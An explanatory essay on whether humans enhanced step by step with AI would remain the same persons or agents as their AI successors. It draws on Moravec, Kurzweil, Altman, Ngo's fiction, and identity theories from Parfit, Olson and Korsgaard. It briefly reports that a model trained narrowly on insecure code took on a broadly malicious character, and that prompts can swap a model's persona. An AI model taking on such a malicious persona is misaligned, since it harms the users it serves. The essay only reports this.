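# Would humans enhanced with AI be the same agents as their AI successors?

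## What is the claim that our AI successors will be us?

An AI successor is an advanced AI system, with or without a biological part, that holds the position in the world that humans hold now. Some writers expect people to become AI successors by enhancing their own mental abilities with technology, first with outside tools and later with implants and replacements for parts of the brain. Other discussions often treat the successors as a separate population that might serve, govern or displace people. The writers who expect people to become the successors rely on the continuity argument, which holds that a person survives each small enhancement in a series, so the AI system at the end is still that person.

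If the argument is sound, the world could come to have no biological humans without anyone having died. But if it fails at some step, people could make the same voluntary choices, reach the same world, and all die in the process without noticing.

### The argument in numbered form

1. People build AI systems, and select among them, as extensions of themselves.
2. An extension that someone uses closely enough becomes part of that person.
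3. Each further step of enhancement is small enough for the person to survive it.
4. A chain of survivals is itself a survival.
5. So the resulting AI systems are the people who began the process, and nothing has replaced them.

This claim is reconstructed from the ideas of a roboticist, an inventor, two technology executives and contributors to online forums, none of whom states all of it in the works discussed below.

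Whether premises 3 and 4 are plausible depends on what "survive" means. If it means remaining numerically the same person, premise 4 is true as a matter of logic. If the person on Monday is the person on Tuesday, and the person on Tuesday is the person on Wednesday, then the person on Monday is the person on Wednesday. But premise 3 is then harder to accept, because every step has to preserve identity. If "survive" instead means staying very similar to one's earlier self, premise 3 is easy to accept, but premise 4 is false because small changes can add up. If each step keeps 99.9 percent of some resemblance and the losses compound, about 37 percent is left after a thousand steps. Theories of personal identity differ over which reading, if either, describes what people want when they want to survive.

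The conclusion that nothing replaces humanity also requires premise 1 to hold for all, or nearly all, of the successors that matter. The other premises concern the fate of one person, and at most they show that a person could become an AI system. They don't show that the AI systems that eventually run the world will have started as people. A company could train a powerful system from scratch, rather than as an extension of someone, and that system could end up running the world first.

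### Where the premises come from

The surgical version of the argument dates from the 1980s. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*, describes a patient who lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain. The surgeon writes a program to simulate this layer and adjusts it until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty, the mind runs on a computer, and the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought.

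*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) argues that this counts as survival because a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, so whatever preserves the process preserves the person. Moravec calls this view "pattern identity" and contrasts it with "body identity", the view that a person is the stuff of a particular human body. The essay also describes less drastic routes. In one, a surgeon cuts the nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain and attaches both ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes on and monitors the traffic. Later it learns to add messages of its own, and it takes over lost functions as the brain fades with age.

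Moravec did not hold premise 1. In *After Life*, the robots come from factories and develop independently, and people could transfer their minds to avoid being left behind by their "artificial progeny". At least one early reader saw no continuation of humanity in *Mind Children*. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) reviewed the book for The New Yorker as a forecast of new life-forms branching off the tree of life.

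The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closer to premise 1 in a dispute with Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier had chosen to leave computers outside his "circle of empathy." In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) used the circle to question where a self ends. He observed that people identify only weakly with their toes, often experience intruding thoughts as foreign, and include loved ones who are physically elsewhere. He then asked whether Lanier would admit neurons to the circle. Computers could already emulate clusters of neurons, so Kurzweil saw no stable place to draw a line between neurons and machines. Both men thought humanity's destiny was in its own hands, and Kurzweil counted technology as part of those hands.

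The argument is weak where it moves from concern to identity. The loved ones inside a person's circle of empathy are still other people, and a computer could also enter the circle without becoming that person. An unclear boundary doesn't support either side, because if nobody can say where a self stops, nobody can say that the machine falls within it. Kurzweil has since made the claim more strongly. In passages from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he expects people to extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, into the cloud and to multiply their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". He compares a mind to an image file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive.

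Elon Musk brought the idea into business with Neuralink, a company that develops brain implants. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says the company's long-term aspiration is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" and that phones, computers and watches already form a "tertiary layer" on human cognition. A World Economic Forum article (2017) described the goal as an interface so complete that users would feel it as another part of their own nervous system. Musk wants this because he fears AI as a separate power. According to Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, which draws on interviews with Musk, he worries that AI will far surpass human intelligence, and that a small group will then monopolise it or it will escape control.

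In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says the merger is already in progress and began a few years earlier. His evidence is that phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He expects the process to be gradual and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario", on the grounds that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. The forms he describes range from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. This range makes it difficult to draw premise 2 from the essay, because a close friend is not part of oneself, and neither is a device that controls one's behaviour.

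Altman returned to the theme in a later post, reported in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, writing that "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* announced that the company was helping to fund a brain-interface laboratory that Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) found that sentence hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay. By late 2026 "the Merge" was a current term in Silicon Valley, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine story about the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. The basic function of that implant, however, is to let a paralysed man move a cursor.

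The idea also appears in online forums as advice on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One contributor proposed building AI as an extension and augmentation of human beings, and suggested that the problem might then disappear because an AI that is part of you is bound to share your aims. Another replied that if you wire a brain to a neural network and train the network to maximise some objective, nothing obvious makes the network copy its values from the brain. This reply is strong because the proposal provides only a physical connection, which doesn't ensure shared aims.

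The table shows how far each of them commits to the four premises in the works named above.

| | 1. AI as extension | 2. Extension becomes part of user | 3. Each step survivable | 4. Chain of survivals is survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | No, machines develop separately | Yes | Yes, with an argument | Yes, with an argument |
| Kurzweil | Yes, for civilisation as a whole | Yes | Implied | Not argued |
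| Musk, in Axios | No, merger is a remedy for separate AI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman | As an aim, in 2026 | In part | Gradual, with survival left open | Not stated |
| Forum proposal | As a recommendation | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

Premise 1 has the least support. Moravec and Musk start by assuming it is false, and Altman and the forum contributor present it as a goal. A plan to avoid replacement is weaker evidence for it than a prediction that replacement will not happen.

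### Four things that might continue

The claim that "our successors will be us" can stand for four different conclusions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

What survives may be the same person, in the strict sense of one individual existing at both times, or the same agent, meaning one continuing source of decisions whose aims and ways of judging carry over. Either may survive without the other. Another of Moravec's gentle routes, in the 1986 essay, is a computer worn like a pair of glasses. It watches its wearer for decades, learns to anticipate every response, and takes over the wearer's life and responsibilities after death. Colleagues and creditors might find that they are still dealing with the same agent. Whether the person has survived is a separate question, since the device learned largely by observing the wearer from outside.

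*After Life* describes the opposite case. Once the patient's mind runs on a computer, Moravec expects the patient to start changing it, first by delaying the onset of boredom. Boredom stops people from spending time on profitless activity, so someone who has turned it down will take up different projects and drop them for different reasons. After enough such adjustments, the patient may still be the same individual but no longer judge things the way they once did.

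A lineage may continue even though no individual does. In the forum essay *Closer to One*, amelia (2025) imagines people digitising their minds and merging with a superintelligence that would be "a version of our greater self". amelia compares this to the Neanderthals, 20 to 40 percent of whose genome survives, scattered in small portions among living humans. Since no Neanderthal is alive, the comparison shows how little a continuing lineage guarantees. Altman, who says humans will be the first species to "design our own descendants", and the economist Robin Hanson, who sees AIs as humanity's descendants, are also describing a lineage. Moravec ends his 1986 essay with a similar view. He argues that competition will reshape any long-lived being until its origins no longer show, so it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry human heritage forward alone or together with transcribed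 people. By this reasoning, the surgery preserves a person only temporarily.

Finally, human values may continue. This is promised in the forum proposal, and it is part of what Altman hopes for when he wants "one team" whose members care about everyone's well-being. Human values could continue even if no one survived, because engineers could in principle give them to a system that had never been a person.

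Some public disagreements look different once these conclusions are separated. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. Altman presents a successful merge with AI as the alternative to humans fading into a side branch of evolution. Both descriptions could fit the same future, in which the lineage continues but the biological species ends.

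### A running example

Richard Ngo's short story *The Gentle Romance* (Asimov Press, January 2025) makes the steps easier to inspect by following one man from his first AI assistant to a mind spread across a colony of others. Ngo is an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

The man, a lonely programmer, starts by switching on the assistant in his augmented-reality glasses for advice. He learns to read its messages as shapes and colours, and finds that it helps him with friends as well as with code.

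He next buys a model of himself, a service that simulates his reasoning and returns what he would think after longer reflection. It learns from the history his glasses have recorded and from his answers about which summary would have been most useful to an earlier version of himself. He and the model influence each other. When he records gentler messages for a few days, the model's voice becomes kinder, and he then finds it easier to be kind to himself. He calls the model his meta-self and comes to regard it as part of his mind, although some of its phrasings make him suspect that the thinking underneath is alien.

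A headset then tracks individual neurons and builds a model of his whole brain, so that he can run copies of parts of his mind in the cloud. An implant writes the copies' memories back into his head. Over a decade, his biological brain becomes a small component of a system that runs on hundreds of processors, and after that a bottleneck. He and his wife, Elena, lie down together in a hospital and let their bodies die, and he "barely feels the transition".

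In the last stage, the man merges with others. The couple join their minds so closely that Ngo switches the pronoun from "he" to "ze", and this joint being later enters a hivemind. The hivemind then splits temporarily so that each member can decide whether to leave for the stars. Ngo returns to "he" for the man, who is alone in his own mind for the first time in decades and looks back with love on the cynical young man he had been.

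The story supports the continuity argument but also raises a problem for it. The joint being cannot be strictly the same person as both the man and Elena, because then the man would be Elena, and he is not. This holds whether or not the earlier steps preserved his identity. Ngo also distinguishes the enhanced man from the AI systems around him. When the man asks early on whether he will become an AI like the assistant, it answers "Kind of, but not really", explaining that its own mind is alien, while his future self will be one he can recognise. Separate AIs still make games and artworks for the couple after their merger, so in this future some successors began as people and others did not. Ngo's *Book Announcement* for a collection of these stories describes their common theme as the struggle to hold onto identity through radical technological change.

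Readers who discussed *The Gentle Romance* online disagreed about whether its hero survives to the end. One admirer thought that if people augment themselves slowly, the pattern that makes them who they are is still them when it runs in silicon, and so considered the outcome good. Another found the hospital scene horrifying and thought that what continued afterwards was at best a copy. A reader who called it an AI's story and not a human's compared the man to a ship dismantled plank by plank to build a house. Others thought he was lost much earlier, when AI was advising him, and saw him as a puppet gradually losing the ability to think for himself.

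These readers were asking different questions. The complaint about the puppet concerns the agent, and it could be correct even though the man is still in his original body. The complaint about the hospital concerns the person. The admirer also argued that even if the characters had foolishly died, the beings at the end valued many of the things the admirer valued, and far worse replacements were possible. This fallback argument defends the survival of values, not of persons. More detail about what the man felt would not resolve the disagreement, because a copy with his memories would also report a smooth transition.

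### Why evolution enters the argument

Moravec's surgeon tries to make a functional duplicate, a part that gives the same outputs as the original for every input, and the patient can test each part with the button. Enhancement can't be tested this way because it is meant to produce outputs that the old brain could not have produced, so the new part has nothing to match. Moravec's patient goes from duplication to enhancement by turning the speed control up a thousandfold.

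What an enhancement leaves intact therefore depends on what human thinking rests on. That includes learning and evolved design, the structure in the brain and body that natural selection produced and the genome passes on. Moravec wrote that evolution took millions of years to give people instinctive knowledge about the world, which engineers would have to put into a robot. Musk made a related point about motives in a 2018 remark that appears on organism.earth's *Elon Musk*. He said the cortex mostly works to keep the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and drive, happy. If that is roughly right, adding a digital layer on top of the cortex leaves the source of a person's aims in place as long as the brain remains. A later step that discards the brain also discards that source, unless somebody has reproduced it.

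Kurzweil gives a reason to think the evolved share is small. He estimates that the genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information once repetitions are removed, and that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome contains. Most of the detail must then come from growth and experience. But a short program can determine what a learner notices, wants and treats as alike, and everything learned afterwards builds on those settings, so the byte count does not measure how much of a mind would change without them.

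For this reason, a small technological change may change the mind a great deal. When Ngo's hero gives up his body, his brain is already a minor component of the whole system, so he loses very little hardware. But earlier in the story he feels shame as a tightening in his chest. If his shame depends on that signal and the software doesn't supply it, he has lost one of the things that guided his decisions. That would put premise 3 in doubt at this step, even though he barely felt it.

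## What would have to persist for someone to remain the same agent?

Suppose the engineers in Ngo's story reproduced everything, including the tightness in the chest that the man felt as shame. The mind that ran after his body died would then be exactly like his. That alone would not make it him, because two different individuals can be exactly alike.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin's brain has the same organisation, and Chalmers thinks it would also have the same conscious states. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still die, so philosophers call the two qualitatively but not numerically identical. Uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, raises the same question of whether the original person survives. Chalmers expects a good enough upload to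 be conscious, but he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed the original brain.

An individual can also change over time and still be the same individual. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives the example of people who believe they will not be the same person after they marry. They expect to change but still exist. Some changes may be great enough to end a person's existence, and the accounts below disagree about which ones.

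The twin is a problem for Moravec's "pattern identity", since the twin has the pattern and is not Chalmers. A defender could answer that the twin's pattern did not come from Chalmers's brain, whereas Moravec's surgeon copies each layer from the patient. That answer is reasonable, but it means the pattern alone is no longer enough, and the defender has to say which ways of passing it on count as survival.

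### Biological accounts

On a biological account, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Eric Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the view that each of us is numerically identical with a human animal. That animal does not need memory or character to keep existing, since it began as an embryo that could not think, and it could go on living in a vegetative state.

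Olson argues that a human animal is sitting in your chair, that the animal is thinking, and that you are the only thinking being in the chair, so you are the animal. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny one of the three premises, and each denial is awkward. For instance, if the animal thinks and you are something else, the chair holds two thinkers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* adds that both thinkers would reason in the same way from the same evidence, so you could never know which of them you were.

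The hardest case for this account is a transplant of the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, which is responsible for most thinking. The person who received yours would remember your life and believe that she was you, and many people agree with her. Olson argues that only an organ has moved from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant, and that you are still the animal it was taken from. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to believe, but they hold that the case for our being organisms outweighs its implausibility.

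Parfit describes a related view, the physical criterion, that avoids this result. On this view, a person survives as long as enough of their brain survives to be the brain of a living person, and nobody else also has enough of it. A person whose brain was transplanted would therefore go with the brain. Neither view allows a person to survive without a brain.

Olson's account also conflicts with a much earlier step in the continuity argument, premise 2. Olson says that if a surgeon replaces an animal's limb with an artificial one, the animal gets smaller and has something inorganic attached to it. By the same reasoning, a brain implant never becomes part of the person, however closely the two work together. Olson's account allows for people who are not animals, so an AI successor could be a person, but it could not be one of the humans who started the process.

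### Psychological accounts

On a psychological account, you are the later being who inherits your mental life in the right way. This gives the popular answer in the transplant case. In the oldest version, which philosophers usually attribute to John Locke, you are whoever had the experiences you now remember.

Thomas Reid found a contradiction in the memory test for identity. In a passage included in *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, he imagines a boy flogged for robbing an orchard, who becomes a brave young officer and finally a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers being the officer but has completely forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is impossible because identity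 is transitive.

Parfit's repair uses two relations, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that the person later carries out, or a belief, desire or trait that the person continues to have. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct connections over any day is "at least half the number of direct connections that hold ...". Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer and all the days between, although he has few direct links to the boy.

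Suppose nearly everyone keeps 1,000 direct connections from each day to the next, which puts the threshold at 500. Someone enhanced so quickly that only 600 of their 1,000 features carry over each day, with new ones replacing the rest, is still above it. If the losses are random, about six of the original 1,000 features remain after ten days. By this measure the same person is still there, because the chain is unbroken. The definition alone therefore requires very little resemblance between the two ends of the chain. The next section discusses whether small steps really do preserve a person.

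Parfit's psychological criterion requires more than continuity. Under this criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no different person is also continuous with the past one. Parfit distinguishes three versions by the cause they require. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause.

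Parfit gives an example that shows why someone would insist that memories have their normal cause. A climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember the shout. But people never recover their last few experiences before such a blow, so he doesn't really remember it, and his apparent memory comes from what his companion told him. Similarly, an AI system trained on someone's diaries and messages may have accurate apparent memories, but they come from testimony.

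Parfit nevertheless prefers the wider versions, and compares psychological continuity with sight. An artificial eye that sent the optic nerve the same signals as a natural one would give its owner something just as good as seeing, even though a purist might deny that it was seeing. Moravec's patient, whose simulated brain layers reliably reproduce the signals of the old tissue, meets the wide version's requirements but not the narrow version's, so the continuity argument requires at least the wide version.

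### Branching, and the closest continuer

Psychological accounts need Parfit's requirement that no different person also be continuous with the original. His earlier paper *Personal Identity* discusses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which a surgeon divides your brain and puts each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lefty and Righty, have your character and seem to remember your life. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, so half a brain can be enough to go on living. If Righty had never woken up, any psychological account would have counted Lefty as you.

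When both are awake, that verdict leads to a contradiction. If you are Lefty and also Righty, then Lefty is Righty. But Lefty and Righty are two people, who can walk into different rooms and think different thoughts, so you cannot be both. And nothing about Lefty gives him a better claim to be you than Righty has.

One reply, which the philosopher David Lewis developed, is that two people were present all along, sharing a body and every thought until the operation separated them. This avoids a contradiction, but it means that the number of people present before the operation depends on whether the operation later happens.

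The more common reply is Parfit's clause, under which neither Lefty nor Righty is you and your existence ends with the division. This also has strange results, because you would survive if one half of your brain lived but cease to exist if both did. If copying a brain state counts as passing on psychological continuity, then copying your mind would end your existence even if it left your brain unharmed. Parfit concluded from such cases that identity is not what matters in survival, a claim that a later section discusses.

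On closest-continuer accounts, which philosophers associate with Robert Nozick, you survive as whichever later candidate is most closely related to you, provided the relation is close enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Nozick with writers who combine mental and physical continuity, so both can count toward how closely a candidate is related to you.

The best argument for the closest-continuer theory is that it gives believable answers about copies. Chalmers describes engineers uploading a man called Dave without damaging his brain. Two conscious beings now exist, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions because he is Dave. A pessimist about uploading can then ask why DigiDave would be Dave if the engineers destroyed the brain, given that he is not Dave when it survives. The closest-continuer theorist can answer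 that BioDave is closer to Dave than DigiDave is while both exist, but that DigiDave is Dave's closest continuer if BioDave does not exist.

This approach makes Dave's survival depend on something outside the being who might be Dave. Of two uploads with the same program and the same apparent memories, one could be Dave and the other not, only because the original body was still alive in the second case. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable. The approach also leaves the problem of equal halves unsolved, because Lefty and Righty tie and so neither is the closest candidate.

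Philosophers have not settled on any of these accounts. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17 percent a biological one, and 12 percent favoured the view that identity is a further fact beyond psychological and biological continuity. In the same survey, 38 percent leaned towards saying that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter, while 31 percent leaned towards saying the person would die. An argument that depends on a psychological account therefore starts from a position that many specialists reject.

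### Acting as one

These accounts are about persons, and a person can persist while almost everything about how they make decisions changes. An organism can survive a complete change of character. Parfit's chain of psychological connections can lead, through small daily changes, to someone with none of the original aims. So even if we could prove that an AI successor was the same person as some human, it might not be the same agent.

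In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard argues that a person is one agent for practical reasons. At any moment you have many desires, some of which conflict, but only one body to act with. Korsgaard imagines the two halves of a brain disagreeing and each sending its own orders to the limbs. Neither half can get anything done until they agree on what to do. Something similar happened to a man after surgeons disconnected his hemispheres, when one of his hands shoved at his wife as the other went to hug her.

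Deliberation requires unity as well. People deciding what to do look for reasons to act on one desire rather than another, instead of waiting to see which is strongest, and in doing so they treat some principle or way of choosing as their own. Korsgaard extends this unity through time because some of the things people choose, such as a career or a friendship, take years. Someone who pursues one has to count on the later occupant of the same body to carry it on. Korsgaard writes that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual explanation that you lead one life because you are one person.

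One objection is that groups also act together, so this kind of unity is easy to achieve. Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes and compares a person to a state. Citizens form a state by adopting a way to settle conflicts and plan together, and no extra entity has to exist behind the arrangement. For now the basic unit of action is a human body, but Korsgaard says this depends on technology.

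A person enhanced with AI might form a single agent with the AI system if the two had to act together, much as two people can for a particular purpose. But that agent could be a new one, just as two countries can unite to form a third. A system could therefore be unified at every moment without having been the same agent throughout. Enhancement could also remove the pressure towards unity. If a mind controlled many bodies, its parts could pursue different plans because they would no longer have to agree on what to do with a single body.

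Korsgaard holds that people remain the same agents through drastic change if they are its authors, meaning that they bring it about or are responsible for it. If someone sincerely wants to be braver, it makes no difference whether they use surgery or years of practice, as long as they start the process themselves. If outside forces alone cause the change, the continuity that matters to the agent breaks.

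A person can therefore persist while the agent arguably does not. In a story by Parfit, quoted in the University of Notre Dame slides, a surgeon holds you captive and operates while you are awake and in pain. The surgeon wipes your memories, gives you apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally replaces your character with Napoleon's. You would presumably dread the pain at every stage, which suggests that you expect to be there to feel it. The organism certainly survives, but by Korsgaard's standard your agency does not, because the surgeon imposed the change and nothing in your earlier judgment led to it. Korsgaard suspects that such examples get their force from pain, which shows how strongly people identify with the animals they also are.

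The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined the reverse case, a society in which everyone over thirty is replicated in new matter once a year. On Olson's view each replica is a different individual, because no organism carries over. Yet the series of replicas can keep promises, raise children and finish a book begun three replicas earlier. Korsgaard counts such a series as one person because it can lead one life. Someone who holds a biological account of persons and Korsgaard's account of agents should say that the series is one agent but many people.

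A rival idea is that goals determine which agent something is. This idea is common in work on AI, where there may be no body for earlier and later agents to share. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes that a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. This is a test of whether something is an agent, not of which agent it is, but it extends naturally to the view that an agent lasts as long as the same coherent goals direct what it does.

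This extension is too weak on its own, for the reason Chalmers's twin illustrates. Two campaigners can want exactly the same law passed and still be two agents. It may also be too strict, since people change their goals when they have children or lose a faith, and few would say that an agent ended each time. Ward argues similarly that an AI self-aware enough to reflect on its goals might change them.

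The two ideas lead to different conclusions about the enhancements that the continuity argument describes. Moravec's patient, once uploaded, chooses to feel less boredom and ends up with different projects. The patient is still the same agent if authorship preserves the agent, but has gradually been replaced by a different one if goals do. A definition of an agent that draws on both ideas gives no clear answer about this case.

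Authorship is also difficult to trace. Korsgaard admits that it is hard to distinguish people who changed themselves from people changed by events, and leaves open what to say about someone transformed by tragedy. Ngo's hero is an even harder case because he chose every step, but an AI adviser and a model of his own mind shaped what he wanted each time. The readers who called him a puppet were in effect denying that he was the author of his changes.

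### Where an AI system begins and ends

To say that a human and an AI successor are the same agent, one must also be able to pick out the AI system. Large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, have no obvious boundary. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of several candidates should count as a mind, if any does:

- The model is the abstract function that its architecture and trained weights define. Thousands of computers can run it at once.
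- A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model.
- A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the work.
- A thread is a conversation that continues even if the company switches it from one model to another partway through.
- A persona is the character that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant.

Both the model and the hardware it runs on are difficult to identify with the entity that a user talks to. The model never changes during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits all of its behavior. One server may handle many conversations at the same time, and successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore argues that the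 user talks to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates for a lasting individual, on grounds close to Parfit's. He argues that little besides the transcript links one step of a model's processing to the next, and that this is not enough for psychological connectedness. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also passes its own internal representations forward. At each new token, components called attention heads retrieve information that the model computed at earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading systems, 8 heads in each of 80 layers connect the prediction at the 101st token to 100 earlier positions. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

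This is good evidence that a conversation carries far more than text. A sceptic may not be satisfied, because the same model could recompute all those signals from the transcript. Whether that makes them less of a connection depends on how much the causal route matters, which is also where Parfit's narrow and wide versions differ.

Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread, but they also propose two boundaries based on personas. One attaches a mind to a persona within a single conversation, and the other to a persona that a model sustains across conversations. They propose these because personas have turned out to be more than passing role-play. For example, a model trained narrowly on insecure computer code can take on a broadly malicious character in unrelated tasks. Other work has found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to such traits. A prompt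 can also change the character partway through a conversation, which leaves the virtual instance in place but arguably replaces the agent, much as Parfit's surgeon does.

The LessWrong post *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes an experiment in which models received a list of alternative identities and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would like to switch to each. For each natural way of drawing the boundary, the experimenter had also written a version with the same boundary but with logical contradictions. These incoherent identities could be stable too, so a model can keep a description of itself that could not be true. Its preference for one boundary is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is correct.

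Copying is easy under each of these boundaries. An operator can save a conversation and continue it in two different ways, producing a split like Lefty and Righty's without surgery. The same persona can appear in a million conversations at once. Copying the weights lets the model run in more places, but the abstract model remains one thing, as a novel does when more copies are printed. Korsgaard argues that a human "type" with many simultaneous copies would not be a person, because the copies would not necessarily lead a common life. By that standard, a model in a million unrelated conversations is not one agent, although a group of copies that planned and acted together might be.

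These problems would arise for a human who became software. Suppose every step up to that point had preserved the person, and someone then started a second copy. The original could be identical to at most one of the two. With a thousand equal copies, Parfit's clause and the closest-continuer account both imply that none of them is the original. The continuity argument can therefore conclude that the resulting AI systems are the people who began the process only if it limits copying, and it doesn't.

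### Verdicts on four cases

The table applies each account to an implanted calculator, a brain whose neurons surgeons replace with functional duplicates, someone who hands their decisions to an AI system, and an AI system trained on a person's records. Most of the verdicts extend the accounts to cases their proponents did not discuss. Chalmers, however, considers rebuilding a mind from records such as recordings, writings and other people's testimony, and suggests that a closest-continuer theorist might count this as survival, at least once the original is gone. How faithfully real systems can model an individual is a separate question.

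When a person delegates decisions to an AI system, every account of personal identity implies that they remain the same person, because the organism is alive, the memories are in place and no rival candidate for being that person has appeared. Only the accounts of agency allow that something could be lost. The decisions remain the person's if they chose the principles that the system applies and can still revise them, but if the system also supplies the principles, the person may be living out another agent's choices.

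| | Implanted calculator | Neurons replaced by functional duplicates | Decisions delegated to an AI | AI trained on a person's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (Olson) | Same person, with a device attached | Same person while the organism lives; a wholly artificial successor is not that person | Same person | Not the same person |
| Psychological (Parfit, any reliable cause) | Same person | Same person, if nobody else is also continuous | Same person | Same person only if enough connections carry over and there is no rival |
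| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Same person | Same person, if close enough and without a closer rival | Same person | Not while the original lives; possibly afterwards |
| Agency as authorship (Korsgaard) | Same agent | Same agent, if the person's plans and way of choosing continue | Same agent if the person sets the principles and can revise them | Different agents while they lead separate lives; unclear afterwards |
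| Agency as shared goals | Same agent | Same agent | Same agent while the AI keeps to the person's goals | Same agent if the goals match, but then so is every other copy |

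## Does changing in small steps preserve the agent?

On most of the accounts above, a person would survive if surgeons replaced their neurons one at a time with functional duplicates. This is not enough to support the continuity argument, because its steps are enhancements, each meant to change the mind a little. Small steps might preserve the person, the agent, both or neither.

### Replacing a brain with duplicates

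Chalmers describes tiny robots that enter the brain. Each attaches itself to one neuron and learns to simulate it. Once the simulation is good enough, the robot takes over the neuron's work and moves on to another. In the end a computer does everything the brain used to do. Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce the behaviour of every part of the brain that matters. If some neural process is not computable, the robots cannot make a duplicate and the argument does not apply.

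At every stage the patient behaves exactly as they would have without the procedure, and still says that they are conscious. Their consciousness could vanish at a single replacement, fade over many, or stay the same throughout.

Suppose consciousness vanished when the robots replaced one particular component. They could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness would then either fade over several pieces or vanish at one of them, and the robots could divide that piece again. If it never faded, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have to make the difference between a full conscious life and none. Chalmers considers this extremely unlikely.

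If experience faded gradually instead, the patient might, halfway through, have lost all experience of sound or see only in black and white. They would still praise the red of a sunset, because every part of the brain sends the same signals as before, and they would presumably believe what they said. Chalmers also finds it hard to believe that someone who reasons normally could be wrong about so much of their own experience, and he concludes that full consciousness most probably persists. He predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously think of them as unconscious.

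That prediction is poor evidence, since duplicates would win people over whether or not they were conscious. The case against fading is open to a similar doubt. People's reports about their experience are normally trustworthy, but here engineers have chosen the new parts because they reproduce those reports. If consciousness depends on biology, a person with these parts would keep reporting the same experiences even as they faded. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen regards Chalmers's argument as the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but argues that it can be resisted.

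In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) describe an experiment that might help, a "chip test" that Schneider devised. Surgeons replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for consciousness with a chip, and researchers look for signs, including the patient's reports, that some aspect of experience has gone. This could expose a faulty chip. But if the chip duplicated the tissue's function perfectly, the test couldn't detect fading experience, because the patient's reports would be normal whether or not experience had faded.

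A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original, so Chalmers argues separately that gradual uploading preserves identity. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon duplicate each month for 100 months. Dave seems to be the same person before and after each operation. If he is, then because identity is transitive, the Dave with a wholly artificial brain at the end is the same person as the Dave at the start.

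Someone who denies that Dave survives has to say either that one of the operations kills him or that survival comes in degrees and the operations kill him slowly over the 100 months. On the first view, the surgeons could divide that month's work into smaller and smaller parts, until the objector had to say that replacing one neuron can end a life. Neurons die all the time, so people might then be dying without knowing it. Chalmers replies to the second view that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would then be a slow death too. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

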